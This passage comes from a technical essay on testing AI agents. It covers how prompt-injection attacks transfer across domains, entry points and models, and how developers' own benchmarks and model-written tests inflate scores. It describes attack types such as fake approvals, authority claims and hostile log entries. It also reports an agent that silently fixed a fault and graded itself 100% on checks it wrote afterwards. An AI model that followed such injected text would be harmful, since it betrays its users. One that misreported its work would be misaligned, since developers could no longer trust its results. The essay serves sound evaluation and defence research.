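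Testers also have to put comparable effort into attacking each agent they compare. In Zhang and colleagues' pooled test with ordinary text, attacks succeeded on 14.3% of banking cases with Claude Opus 4.7 and 19.0% with GPT-5.5, compared with 97.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger models may well be more resistant, but part of the difference may come from how the attacks were found, because the automated searches targeted Haiku directly while only the human experts targeted the other two.

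If the company's search finds no successful attack, the company can report that none succeeded within the stated budget. The true success rate could still be above zero, even if 250 attempts all failed.

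## Whether robustness carries over from one domain to another

Suppose the company runs both architectures in all eight domains without attacks, then attacks them in accounting only. It finds that planning and checking helps in most domains and resists more attacks than the plain loop in accounting. Neither result shows what happens when a hostile log entry reaches the agent in network operations. To predict that from these results, the company would have to assume that attacks have about the same effect in every domain.

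Robustness in one domain does not carry over to another. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested one fixed attack against agents built on 13 models in AgentDojo's four environments, changing only the attacker's goal. When the attack text arrived in a tool's output, it succeeded in an average of 58.2% of attempts in the Slack environment and 10.2% in Workspace, which simulates email, calendars and files. A developer who tested only in Workspace would have badly underestimated the risk in Slack.

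### A grid of domains and conditions

The company can arrange its tests in a grid, with a row for each domain and a column for each condition. The table shows four of the eight rows, with invented results. Each cell gives the result for the planning-and-checking architecture first, then the result for the plain loop. Higher figures are better in the first two columns, and lower figures are better in the last two.

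| Domain | Normal: tasks completed | Perturbed: tasks completed | Static attack: attempts that succeeded | Adaptive attack: attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 80% / 62% | 74% / 56% | 2% / 6% | 20% / 44% |
| Clinical guidelines | 52% / 40% | 46% / 34% | 0% / 4% | 22% / 46% |
| Archival history | 46% / 50% | 28% / 44% | 2% / 4% | 24% / 46% |
| Network operations | 57% / 50% | 51% / 44% | 0% / 2% | 58% / 40% |

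The plain loop loses six points in every domain under perturbation. This uniform loss suggests a shared cause, such as poor handling of timeouts, so one fix might help in every domain.

The planning-and-checking architecture also loses six points in three of the domains, but it loses 18 in archival history. The larger loss suggests that something in that domain interacts badly with the design. The added letters may have worsened the final check's trouble with conflicting sources. The company could change how the check handles conflicting sources, or leave archival history out of its claim.

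In network operations, the adaptive attack changes which architecture ranks first. An attacker might write a log entry stating that the repair is incomplete until a certain port is open. The plain loop may ignore this, but the final check compares the result with the logs and sends the agent back to open the port. The same check that stops fraudulent payments in accounting would then help the attacker. Averaged over the four domains, attacks succeed 31% of the time against the planning-and-checking architecture and 44% against the plain loop. A customer who saw only these averages would choose the weaker architecture for network operations. They could not have learned this from the static column either, since it shows almost no successful attacks in that domain.

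The reversal could still be due to chance. With ten attacked tasks and five attempts at each, an 18-point gap is only nine attempts, which two unusual tasks could produce. The company should read the records and attack more tasks in that domain before redesigning anything. It also needs to record how many user tasks each architecture completed under attack, which the table omits for readability.

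### Which cells to fill first

A normal cell takes 30 runs per architecture. Under the search rule set out earlier, an adaptive cell with ten tasks can take 10 × 2 × 200 = 4,000 queries per architecture, more than 130 times as many.

A company short of money should therefore fill the whole normal column first, because it is cheap and nobody can interpret the other columns without it. The company should then fill two adaptive cells, one in a development domain and one in the held-out domain where a mistake would do the most harm, which here is network operations. Two very different domains are more likely to reveal a reversal than two similar ones. It should also run the perturbed tests, including the harmless controls, in the same two domains.

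In the remaining domains, the company can replay the attacks that its two searches found. This takes little work and is a harder test than a benchmark's standard attacks. But where it has only replayed old attacks, it should not claim that its architecture resists an adaptive attacker.

### Attacks that worked in new environments

How much a replay shows depends on whether attacks carry over between domains. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US, reports an early test of this. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute attacked agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. They developed attacks on a random selection of Workspace tasks, then tried them on held-out Workspace tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

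The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments without being adapted to them. CAISI concluded that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the environment they are attacking.

The experiment also included five attack tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the average would have risen to almost 100%. Some tasks must therefore be much less likely to succeed than others. For example, the average would be 80% if four tasks always succeeded at least once and the fifth never did. The company should report the results for each attacker's goal separately, since a rare success at stealing files may matter more than frequent success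 at sending a harmless email.

Later work found that attacks on stronger models do not carry over so easily. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, had an attacking model search for wording that would work across many attack goals and user tasks. They ran the search on 18 goal-task combinations from the Workspace, banking and Slack environments and held out the travel environment. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the attacks worked almost as well in travel as on the combinations used in the search. Against GPT-5, they still worked on new combinations from the original three environments, but their success rate in travel was 0%.

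The wording of the attacks may explain this. Blunt claims of authority often worked on the small model, and they make as much sense in a bank as in a travel agency. They mostly failed on GPT-5, where the successful attacks fitted in with the user's task and so depended more on the setting. However, travel may also have been harder to attack in general, and only a new search for attacks in that domain could tell the two explanations apart.

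Newer models show a similar decline. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks developed in one domain succeeded against GPT-6-Luna on 48.2% of first attempts in that domain, but on only 14.4% and 2.4% in two others. Static attacks had a 0% success rate in all three domains.

Evidence of transfer can also be weaker than it looks. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), attacks written for an email assistant were reused unchanged against a coding agent built on GPT-4o and succeeded 37.0% of the time. But the coding agent's task was to analyse a file of emails, and it had a tool for sending email. Although its system prompt was new, much of its work was the same as the email assistant's, so this is closer to transfer to a new task than to a new domain.

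### The same text at another entry point

The company's specialist attacker can reach the agent through invoices, delivery terms or a tool's description. A grid that covers only one of these routes may be wrong in every row. Sakib and colleagues tested this by putting identical text in either a tool's output or its description, while keeping the user's task, the attacker's goal and the architecture the same.

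Changing the attack's entry point reversed which model was more robust in 35 of the 78 pairs (44.9%). Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 54.9% of attempts through tool outputs and 6.8% through descriptions, while for Gemini 3 Flash the figures were 8.8% and 74.6%. No attacks through tool outputs succeeded against GPT-5.4 in any of the four environments, but attacks through descriptions succeeded 18.1% to 40.5% of the time.

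For most models, testing only tool outputs slightly underestimated attack success at the weaker entry point. The mean underestimate was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was only 1.4. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of the mean, and without them it falls to 2.1 points. Testing only tool outputs can therefore produce a large error for a few models, and a developer cannot identify those models without testing both entry points.

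Sakib and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a model's weaker entry point in an unseen domain. For each model, they picked the entry point that was weaker on average in three environments and checked it in the fourth. The choice was right in 76.9% of 52 cases, with a plausible range of 59.6% to 92.3%. This is a modest improvement on always choosing the tool's output, which would have been right in about 65% of cases, counting ties as correct. The method failed for unfamiliar models, because predictions from other companies' models did worse than testing tool outputs alone.

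A small direct test did as well as the prediction from other domains. Trying both entry points on five pairs of user and attacker tasks in the new domain recovered 73% of what a tester would gain by always knowing which entry point was weaker, compared with 72% for the prediction. Testing five pairs takes so few resources that the company has no reason to rely on the prediction.

Defences also need testing to see whether their protection carries over. In the banking environment, repeating the user's request after each tool call lowered the success rate of attacks placed in tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks placed in tool descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. All these results come from one family of attack text, and the pattern might differ if an attacker wrote separate text for each entry point.

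### One-way transfer between models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger collection of attacks, from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

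Participants found successful attacks on every model. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This rate also varied with the kind of work: 2.5% for coding agents, 3.1% for agents that operate a screen, and 4.8% for agents that call other tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% when it operated a screen and 8.9% when it called tools. Participants chose what to attack, so some of these differences may reflect where skilled people spent their time.

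The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern with agents that browse the web. Attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1.

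Some attacks also carried over between scenarios. One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions. But when Dziemian and colleagues listed the three most successful strategies for each kind of agent, only one appeared on more than one list. An attack library built for coding agents would therefore be a poor test of an agent that operates a screen.

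A failed replay is also weak evidence, because many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model they had originally succeeded against. Each model continued a prepared conversation for a single turn, so the competition could not show how different architectures would have changed the results.

### AgentBeats

The AgentBeats Security Arena tested the architectures. The cloud company Lambda ran this competition with the University of California, Berkeley, in spring 2026. Teams built attacking and defending architectures around the same model, gpt-oss-20b. The teams practised on ten public scenarios, and the organisers then scored them on 21 held-out ones, such as approving expenses or reordering stock. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could learn from each reply, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

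In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), the share of successful attacks on the held-out scenarios ranged from 5.7% for the best of 21 defending architectures to 32.2% for the worst, a spread of 26.5 points with the model held constant. Excluding two defenders that had many technical failures reduces the spread to 23.7 points. Attack success had almost no correlation with success on harmless tasks, so the safer defenders do not seem to have resisted attacks by refusing to work. However, the harmless tasks came from the practice scenarios, and the teams may have changed their agents before the held-out scenarios.

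The scenarios that were dangerous for one architecture were mostly dangerous for the others too. Attack success rates in each scenario against the organisers' simple baseline had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the average rates against the other 20 defenders. The company can therefore look for weak domains with less work by first attacking only the plain loop in each one. This would miss a weakness that only the planning-and-checking architecture has, as in the invented network result, so the domain where failures would do the most harm still needs a search against both.

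The ranking of three models by resistance to attack reversed between two scenarios. In one, a coding assistant had to protect an earlier user's password, and attacks succeeded in 50% of battles against Claude Opus 4.6, 10% against GPT-5.4 and 5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the other, the agent had to reject a weak conference paper, and attacks succeeded in 0% of battles against Claude, 1.7% against GPT-5.4 and 43.3% against Gemini. The organisers had picked these scenarios because a first round showed large gaps between models, but these figures come from 60 further battles per model.

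The replays of successful attacks complicate the rule about one-way transfer. Attacks succeeded 67.2% of the time on the model they were found on and 11.8% on the other two. Those found on GPT-5.4 worked 72.2% of the time on Gemini, the weakest of the three overall, but those found on Claude Opus 4.6 worked there only 8.3% of the time. Each of the two Gemini figures is based on only 12 attacks. Still, an attack that exploits a weakness peculiar to a strong model may fail against a weaker one.

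Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, the organisers' less technical account, examines which attacks carried over between scenarios. Of 1,433 winning attacks, 46% fell into four broad types that together worked in 14 of the 21 scenarios. One type, a made-up earlier approval, worked on both the expense clerk and the stock agent. Six other types were each concentrated in a single scenario.

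The idea of the attack carried over between scenarios, but the attackers rewrote the text for each one. Details mattered, since about 9% of successful attacks had an almost identical version that failed, sometimes because of a single word. In the conference scenario, claiming only that the criteria had changed did not work, but a similar claim worked once it mentioned an upload error and the review committee.

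Attackers can also overfit to their practice domains. Two teams moved at least 13 places between the public and held-out rankings. The team that fell had built an attacker that identified the scenario and chose a specialised method for it, while the team that rose had used a general list of methods. A company that develops its attacks only in accounting could end up with a specialised attacker that fails in other domains, and wrongly conclude that its agent is secure there.

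### When a new domain needs new attacks

An old attack that still works is enough to show that an agent is vulnerable. If a fake approval that fooled the agent in accounting also fools it in customs rules, the company has found a weakness without a new search. Old attacks can also give a reasonable estimate of how vulnerable the agent is on new tasks in a domain the company has already searched, provided the agent, tools and entry points are unchanged. CAISI's 81% on held-out Workspace tasks is an example.

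Showing that an agent is secure in a new domain requires a new search for attacks, especially if the domain brings new tools, a new entry point or a new goal for the attacker. For instance, none of the accounting attacks was written to cause a network outage. A change of model also calls for new attacks, because the weak scenarios and entry points may differ between models. New attacks are most needed when the model already resists most attacks, since the few that work are more likely to depend on details of the domain.

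If the company cannot tell which case applies, it can run a pilot on ten tasks in the new domain. It first rewrites the old attacks to use the new domain's documents and authorities, and tries them at each entry point. An invented purchase approval, for example, becomes an invented customs ruling. It then runs a new adaptive search on the same tasks. If the old attacks succeed on six tasks and the search succeeds on seven, the old attacks are probably good enough for the remaining tasks. If the old attacks succeed on only one and the search succeeds on seven, the domain needs a full search. If neither succeeds on any, the pilot has not shown that the old attacks are adequate, and the company should give the search a larger budget before relying on them. The company should run the pilot on both architectures, because attacks developed against the plain loop may never have had to get past a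 final check.

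## What goes wrong when developers design their own benchmark

The company behind the planning-and-checking architecture makes most of the decisions in its own test, including which domains to use and when to stop searching for attacks. These decisions can put its architecture ahead even if nobody cheats, because when two ways of running a test both look reasonable, people tend to prefer the one that gives the result they hoped for.

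### Eight honest choices

The examples in the table are invented. Each is a decision that a conscientious engineer could defend.

| Choice | How it can favour the company's agent | Sign in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | The company picks fields it knows, where the documents settle the answer and the final check works well | No rule for choosing domains, and none in which the agent loses |
| Tasks | Engineers look for flaws in the tasks their agent failed, and remove the flawed ones | Fewer tasks than planned, with no dated list of exclusions |
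| Baselines | The plain loop is an old version that no customer would buy | No comparison with a simple but strong alternative |
| Tuning effort | The planning prompt goes through 40 versions and the plain loop's prompt through one | The baseline runs on default settings, or the paper describes tuning only the new agent |
| Attacks | The attack writers know which tricks the final check can catch | The attacks match the defence closely, or every agent faces the same static set |
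| Graders | The rubric gives credit for explaining each step, which the plan encourages | Criteria that reward a feature of one architecture |
| Metrics | The average lead is small, so the paper leads with success in all of five runs | The main metric changes between experiments or between a team's papers |
| Stopping point | The company adds tasks when the lead is four points and stops when it reaches six | Unexplained differences in the number of tasks or runs |

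These signs are reasons to ask questions, but they don't prove much, since a small budget can produce them too. A paper without them doesn't prove much either. Zhu and colleagues found that 80% of the agent benchmarks they assessed were presented without acknowledgment of their design weaknesses.

Developers can favour their own method without leaving any sign of it. Boulesteix and Eugster (2018), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, point out that researchers who get a bad result from their own method will look stubbornly for a programming error, but will often accept a bad result from a competing method. If the planning-and-checking agent scores 20% in chemistry, the company's engineers will search its records for a mistake, but they may accept the same score from the plain loop without checking.

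Trying many versions and reporting the best one also inflates the score, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose the company tests ten versions of its planning prompt on the same 150 tasks, and every task is a coin toss for every version. Each measured success rate then has a standard error of √(0.25/150), or about 4.1 percentage points. The highest of the ten will be on average 1.54 standard errors, or 6.3 points, above the true rate of 50%. The company would pass its five-point target without having improved anything. Real tasks are less random than coin tosses, so the effect would usually be smaller, but the only simple way to remove it is a new run on new tasks.

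### New methods in their own papers and in later ones

The best evidence on this problem comes from statistics and bioinformatics, where researchers have studied for more than a decade how their colleagues test new data analysis methods. In *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) screened about 5,100 articles from seven journals for work on supervised classification (teaching a program to sort cases into known categories). They found 55 articles that compared at least two methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method and 12 only compared existing ones.

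None of the 43 papers concluded that its new method was worse than the others. Roughly a third presented the new method as generally better, a third as equally accurate with some other advantage, and a third as only similar. Five of the 12 papers that only compared existing methods named no clear winner. The categories are subjective, and the survey can't separate the effect of tests that favored the new method from that of selective publishing, because a team whose method fails usually doesn't write a paper about it.

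In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) examined how the same pairs of methods compared in different papers. Suppose the inventors of method B report that it beats method A, and the inventors of method C later compare C with both. The later paper's comparison of A and B is neutral because C's inventors have no stake in which of those two does better. The researchers applied this approach to methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical changes to DNA.

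In the papers that introduced them, the newer methods beat the older ones in 18 of 19 pairs (94.7%). In later neutral papers, they won 64.3% of 77 comparisons, counting ties as half a win. When the researchers counted every separate experiment within the papers, the figures were 83.2% and 61.2%. Equally good methods would have won half the time, so the newer ones were better on average. But their advantage looked much more dependable in their inventors' papers than it was.

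Part of this drop would occur even if every test were fair. Methods that got lucky in their first test are more likely to be published, and luck doesn't carry over to the next test. The study also counted wins and losses but not their size, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral. Whatever the cause, the published lead that a reader uses to choose a method is probably too large.

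### 288 ways to rank the same methods

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much room honest choices leave. They took the results of a published comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, based on 18 data sets. Then they ranked the methods again under every combination of four choices:

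- which data sets to include (all 18, or one of eight subsets defined by properties such as the number of patients)
- which of two standard measures of accuracy to use
- how to fill in results when a method crashed (four ways)
- how to combine results across data sets (four ways)

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of them, and four others ranked as high as second. The remaining method, which uses no information about the individual patient, ranked no higher than third. Ten of the 13 methods came last or tied for last at least once.

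A researcher could get a good result without trying all 288 combinations. The team simulated someone who goes through the four choices in order and keeps whichever option most helps a favourite method. For eight of the 13 methods, this produced the best rank the method could achieve, and only two methods needed more than two changes. The accuracy measure and the data sets affected the rankings most.

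However, some rankings were more common than others. One method that used only ordinary clinical information came first or second in about half of the rankings, so the full set is still informative. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences in accuracy.

The company has a similar amount of freedom. It could average all five held-out domains or drop any one of them (six options), report average success or success in all runs, count crashed runs as failures or rerun them, and weight domains equally or by number of runs. These choices give 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 possible leads from the same records.

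A single scoring choice can remove an architecture's advantage. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) rescored saved answers to 1,540 questions about long conversations by how many words each shared with the correct answer. Scoring the whole response put an architecture with extra memory instructions 2.02 points ahead of its baseline (plausible range 1.47 to 2.50). Scoring only the final answer line of the same responses gave a difference of −0.04 points (−1.18 to 1.19). In a second pass, the differences were +0.66 and −0.70 points, respectively.

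### Re-testing methods on each other's designs

If each team's test favors its own method, exchanging the tests should show it. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) tried this with two pairs of methods in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, and called the procedure cross-design validation. They first reproduced each method's results using the data sets, competing methods and performance measures from its original paper. Then they tested the method using the design from the other paper in the pair.

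PINSPlus and NEMO sort cancer patients into subtypes. SFMEB and MBCdeg look for genes whose activity differs between two conditions.

| Method | On its inventors' design | On the other team's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Clearly best, with significant survival differences between its groups in 25 of 34 data sets | Among the three worst by the number of data sets with such differences |
| NEMO | Best or joint best by the number of data sets with significant results | Still best, though with 16 significant results where PINSPlus had 25 |
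| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 simulated settings | Behind every competitor in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Good when few genes differed, but failed in some other settings | Behind every competitor in 10 of 15 settings |

Three of the four methods did worse on the other team's design. To find out why, the researchers swapped the data sets, competitors and measures separately, and the data sets had the largest effect in both pairs. This was surprising in the cancer pair because both teams had used the same public archive. PINSPlus's test covered 34 cancer types, including all ten in NEMO's test, and PINSPlus had found significant differences in nine of those ten. The data sets differed mainly in how each team had cleaned and filtered them. Two teams testing agents on customs rules could differ in the same way if one supplied searchable text and the other scanned pages.

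NEMO's inventors took their design from a comparison they had published before NEMO appeared in print. That may be why it held up, but we can't tell from one method.

Bias is only one possible explanation for the other three results. The re-testers had to choose settings for methods they had not invented, and the inventors might have chosen better settings. A new test design can also fail to test a method's main strength. For instance, SFMEB doesn't need a correction step that most of its competitors require, but this advantage matters less on data where the correction is easy. Some errors also work against a method's inventors. A mistake in SFMEB's original scoring had affected only its competitors' results, and correcting it increased SFMEB's lead.

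The experiment covers only four methods, so its three-out-of-four result is not an estimate of how often this happens. The researchers stopped at four because they found so few papers whose public code reproduced the results. Teams that publish working code may well be more careful than average.

### How far this carries over to agents

Data sets play much the same role for a statistical method as domains and tasks do for an agent, so the central finding probably carries over, though the size of the effect may differ. An agent's developers also choose tools, prompts, graders and attacks, which gives them more opportunities to favour their own design than the inventors of a statistical method have. But checking whether a router works leaves less room for interpretation than checking whether groups of patients differ in a meaningful way.

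Research on multi-agent debate comes closer. In these architectures, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) re-tested five such architectures with four models on nine benchmarks, allowing each architecture about six model calls per question.

Whether the debate architectures appeared to help depended on the baseline. With GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, the five architectures scored between 67.9% and 80.4%, all higher than the 65.3% from asking the model directly. But telling the model to think step by step gave 80.7%, and taking a majority vote over several such answers gave 82.1%. No debate architecture significantly beat step-by-step prompting in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

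Multi-Persona's developers had compared their architecture with step-by-step prompting only on a data set that they introduced themselves and had not fully released. Some original claims held up when re-tested, such as the AgentVerse architecture's lead on a programming benchmark. The researchers who ran the new tests were not entirely neutral either, since they used the results to introduce their own improvement, which mixes different models in one debate.

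*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that some debate methods beat a single agent and others did worse, while all of them used a lot of tokens. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that one agent working through the same steps could match a team of agents built on the same model. A developer who compared the team only with a bare model would have wrongly attributed the gain from those steps to teamwork.

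The most direct numbers come from *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), in which models acted as the developers and built agents for seven business tasks, such as reviewing invoices or rebooking flights. Each model interviewed a simulated customer, wrote its own tests, and improved its agent until the score stopped rising or the budget ran out. The researchers then tested the agent on held-out cases.

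Of 132 builds, 86 (65%) reached a nearly perfect score on the builder's own tests, which typically contained only seven or eight cases. The researchers examined 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8 step by step, leaving out eight that had nothing left to improve after the first test. The agents improved by an average of 16.9 points on the builder's tests and 3.2 points on the held-out tests. For the airline task, the gains were 37.4 and 6.0 points.

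The home-made tests were still useful. Both scores changed in 11 steps, and in ten of those they moved in the same direction. But in six of the 24 steps, the builder's score rose while the held-out score did not change, so the builder kept a revision that hadn't helped. Human teams write larger tests and spend more time on them, so they may overstate their gains by less than a factor of five.

### Tests written by models

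Developers increasingly have a model write their tests, which looks like a way to take their own preferences out of the process. It introduces the model's preferences instead. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, then gave every test to every model. Because some tests were harder than others, they compared relative scores:

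relative score = the model's accuracy / the average accuracy of a group of reference models

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a test written by people

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These figures are fractions of the reference models' average score, so if those models average 60% on a test, self-bias adds about 6.2 percentage points to the author's score in mathematics and about 3.5 in language understanding.

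Wrong answers in the key were the main cause. A model that gets a rule wrong tends to make the same mistake when writing the key and taking the test, so it gets credit for a wrong answer. In mathematics, this effect was 0.092. Choosing subjects that suited the model contributed 0.025, and its writing style contributed 0.021. The three effects add up to more than the total, so they must overlap. The exact split is uncertain because part of the analysis used another model in place of human experts.

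Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied what happens when the model that writes a benchmark also grades it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several less common languages, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every set of texts into English, and the model that had written the set graded the translations. Every model ranked itself first, so at least two of them were wrong.

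Models were more biased toward themselves when they both wrote and graded a test than when they only wrote it. The researchers measured this bias as the difference between the average rank a model gave itself and the rank the other two models gave it. When an independent program did the grading, a model's own test improved its rank by 0.09 to 0.24 places. When the model also graded the test, its rank improved by 0.26 to 0.55 places. Claude Opus 4 had the largest increase in bias, from 0.09 to 0.55.

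The researchers link the bias to a lack of variety in what the models write. In a language it handles poorly, a model repeats a few phrases, which it then translates better than its competitors do. When the models wrote in English, the bias in translation mostly disappeared. On open-ended questions in English and Korean, it was also close to zero for two of the models, but GPT-4.1 still had a bias towards itself of about 0.2 places, almost as much as in Bemba. So a company can't assume that writing its tests in English removes the bias.

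Models don't always favour their own work when grading. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro judged its own plans correct 3.3 percentage points more often than people did. The gap was larger for plans by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (6.7 points) and InternVL3.5 (8.3 points). This result concerns only grading, and a fair grader can't correct a test that already suits one model.

### When one model family does everything

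At first sight, self-bias shouldn't affect the company's claim, because both of its architectures use the same model and would benefit equally. But the final check is an extra call to that model. Suppose the model also wrote the 30 customs tasks and got three of the answers in the key wrong. The plain loop happens to repeat one of these mistakes. The planning-and-checking agent repeats all three, because its check keeps returning it to the model's usual reading of the rule. It gains two tasks, or 6.7 points in customs rules, for being wrong more consistently. (These numbers are invented.)

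The errors can then hide one another. A grader from the same family is likely to make the same error and accept the mistaken code. If the grader also writes the attacks, it may leave out tricks that it doesn't classify as dangerous, and then miss the damage when one of them works. The bias could also go the other way, because text in a model's own style might be unusually effective at manipulating it. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested attacks, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

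*AEVAL* (2026) describes a circular evaluation in which an agent tested instructions that developers had written for it. The first run failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent fixed the instructions without reporting it, reran them, and gave itself 100% on checks it had written after seeing the corrected output. The developers would have shipped the fault to their users.

Using several models to build a benchmark helps. Yuan and colleagues had models reword one another's questions, correct one another's answer keys and contribute to a combined test. This raised the average correlation between its scores and those from a test written by people from 0.655 to 0.833. Mistakes that all the models share would remain, so people still need to check a sample of the answer key. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recommends grading from records in outside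 systems. That suits the company's router tasks, but it can't settle a disagreement between historians because no outside system records the right answer.

### Separate authors, sealed tasks and a registered analysis

The simplest remedy is to divide the work. One group builds the agent, another writes the tasks and a third writes the attacks, and the task writers don't know how either architecture works. This stops engineers from writing tasks around their design. But the groups still share an employer, and a task writer who knows that a product launch depends on the result may hesitate to include a task the agent could fail. The groups are also less independent than they appear if they all use the same model to draft their work.

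A sealed test set protects against repeated tries. Somebody outside the engineering team holds the tasks, the company hands over a fixed version of each architecture, and the holder runs both and releases all the results at once. After that, the set can't be used as a sealed test again. The memory audit applies this rule strictly and would not describe a new run on the 1,540 questions as an untouched evaluation, because they had already been analysed. A sealed set can still be biased. If it contains only domains that suit the final check, the result will be flattering no matter who runs the test.

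Registering the analysis means depositing a dated plan where the company can't change it later. The plan would name the main metric, the domains, the treatment of crashed runs, the averaging rule and the stopping point, which reduces the 48 possible leads to one. The company can still report the other 47 if it labels them as extra. If something unforeseen happens, such as the grader breaking, it can depart from the plan and explain why, preferably before anyone knows which architecture the change would help. Nießl and colleagues (2022) point out that registration doesn't stop researchers from choosing a favourable design at the outset. They suggest adopting a design from an earlier study by other people, at least as an additional test.

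### Fair baselines and exchanged tests

Equal tuning means giving the plain loop the same development tasks, number of trial versions and engineering hours as the new architecture. Equal motivation is harder to arrange, but the company could hire a specialist in plain loops and pay them a bonus if the plain loop wins. In some statistical comparisons, the inventors of every method run their own methods. This shows how well each method works in expert hands, but most customers will use the agent without its inventors' help.

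The company can also repeat the cross-design experiment with a competitor. Each team runs both agents on both suites, using the same model and spending limit. The results below are invented.

| | Company's suite | Competitor's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Planning-and-checking agent | 55% | 48% |
| Competitor's agent | 49% | 52% |

The company's agent leads by six points on the company's benchmark, and the other agent leads by four points on its own developer's benchmark. Averaging the two results would give the company's agent a one-point lead, but that average doesn't describe any real customer's work. It is more useful to swap the tasks, graders and settings one at a time, as Nießl and colleagues did, and see which swap changes the winner. If swapping the tasks does, customers can check which benchmark's tasks are more like their own work.

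*Beyond Recall* (2026) describes several companies that sell memory systems for agents and publish scores on the same benchmark. One, Mem0, reports 91.6 for its own system and disputes a score of 84 that its competitor Zep claimed. The two companies have not settled their disagreement over method, so a customer can't tell from these numbers which system is better.

An exchange takes some engineering, because agents use different formats for tools and tasks. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) connects six multi-agent configurations and a single agent to common tasks, tools, scoring rules and token counts, which is roughly what two companies would need. Matching budgets can still be difficult. Srivastava and colleagues did not apply their own architecture's limits to commercial coding agents, and one of them, Claude Code, used two to three times as many tokens per build when its prompt asked it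 to test and improve its work. The missing limits don't fully explain the difference, since their architecture never reached its token limit. An exchange also can't reveal a weakness that both suites miss.

### An outside evaluator

Boulesteix and Eugster define a comparison as neutral if its main purpose is the comparison itself, its authors are reasonably neutral, and they choose the methods, data and measures by rational criteria. A researcher who has used several of the methods in practice is better suited to run such a comparison than one who recently invented a competing method.

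For agents, neutrality also depends on the contract, which should let the evaluator publish any result. The company may correct factual errors and ask for the removal of details that would help an attacker, but it may not block publication or choose which results appear. Otherwise it could commission four evaluations and release only the best one, which is the ten-prompts problem on a larger scale.

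Even an independent evaluator has to make choices, and the 288 rankings came from a study meant to be neutral. Evaluators may also configure an unfamiliar agent badly, or soften their conclusions because they want more work from the company. Results from several evaluators using different test suites would be more convincing than results from one. Evaluators should let the company check its agent's settings before the test starts.

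### What a home-made suite is good for

Developers still have good reasons to write their own tests. Public benchmarks cover software repair far better than customs rules or parish registers, so in many fields the first test suite has to come from someone who wants to sell an agent. Private tasks are also less likely to have leaked into a model's training data, so they can be a better test than a well-known public benchmark run by a neutral team.

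Developers' own benchmarks don't always favor their systems. Srivastava and colleagues built an agent-building architecture as a measuring instrument, and with Claude Opus 5 it scored 55.7% on their benchmark, behind the 59.1% of Anthropic's Claude Code. But they had less reason than a vendor to want their architecture to win.

A benchmark's neutrality hardly matters for regression testing, which checks whether a new version still does what the old one did. If the agent approved the invoice for 40 chairs last week and rejects it today, something has broken, no matter who wrote the task. The grader still has to be separate from the agent, as the case of the silent repair shows.

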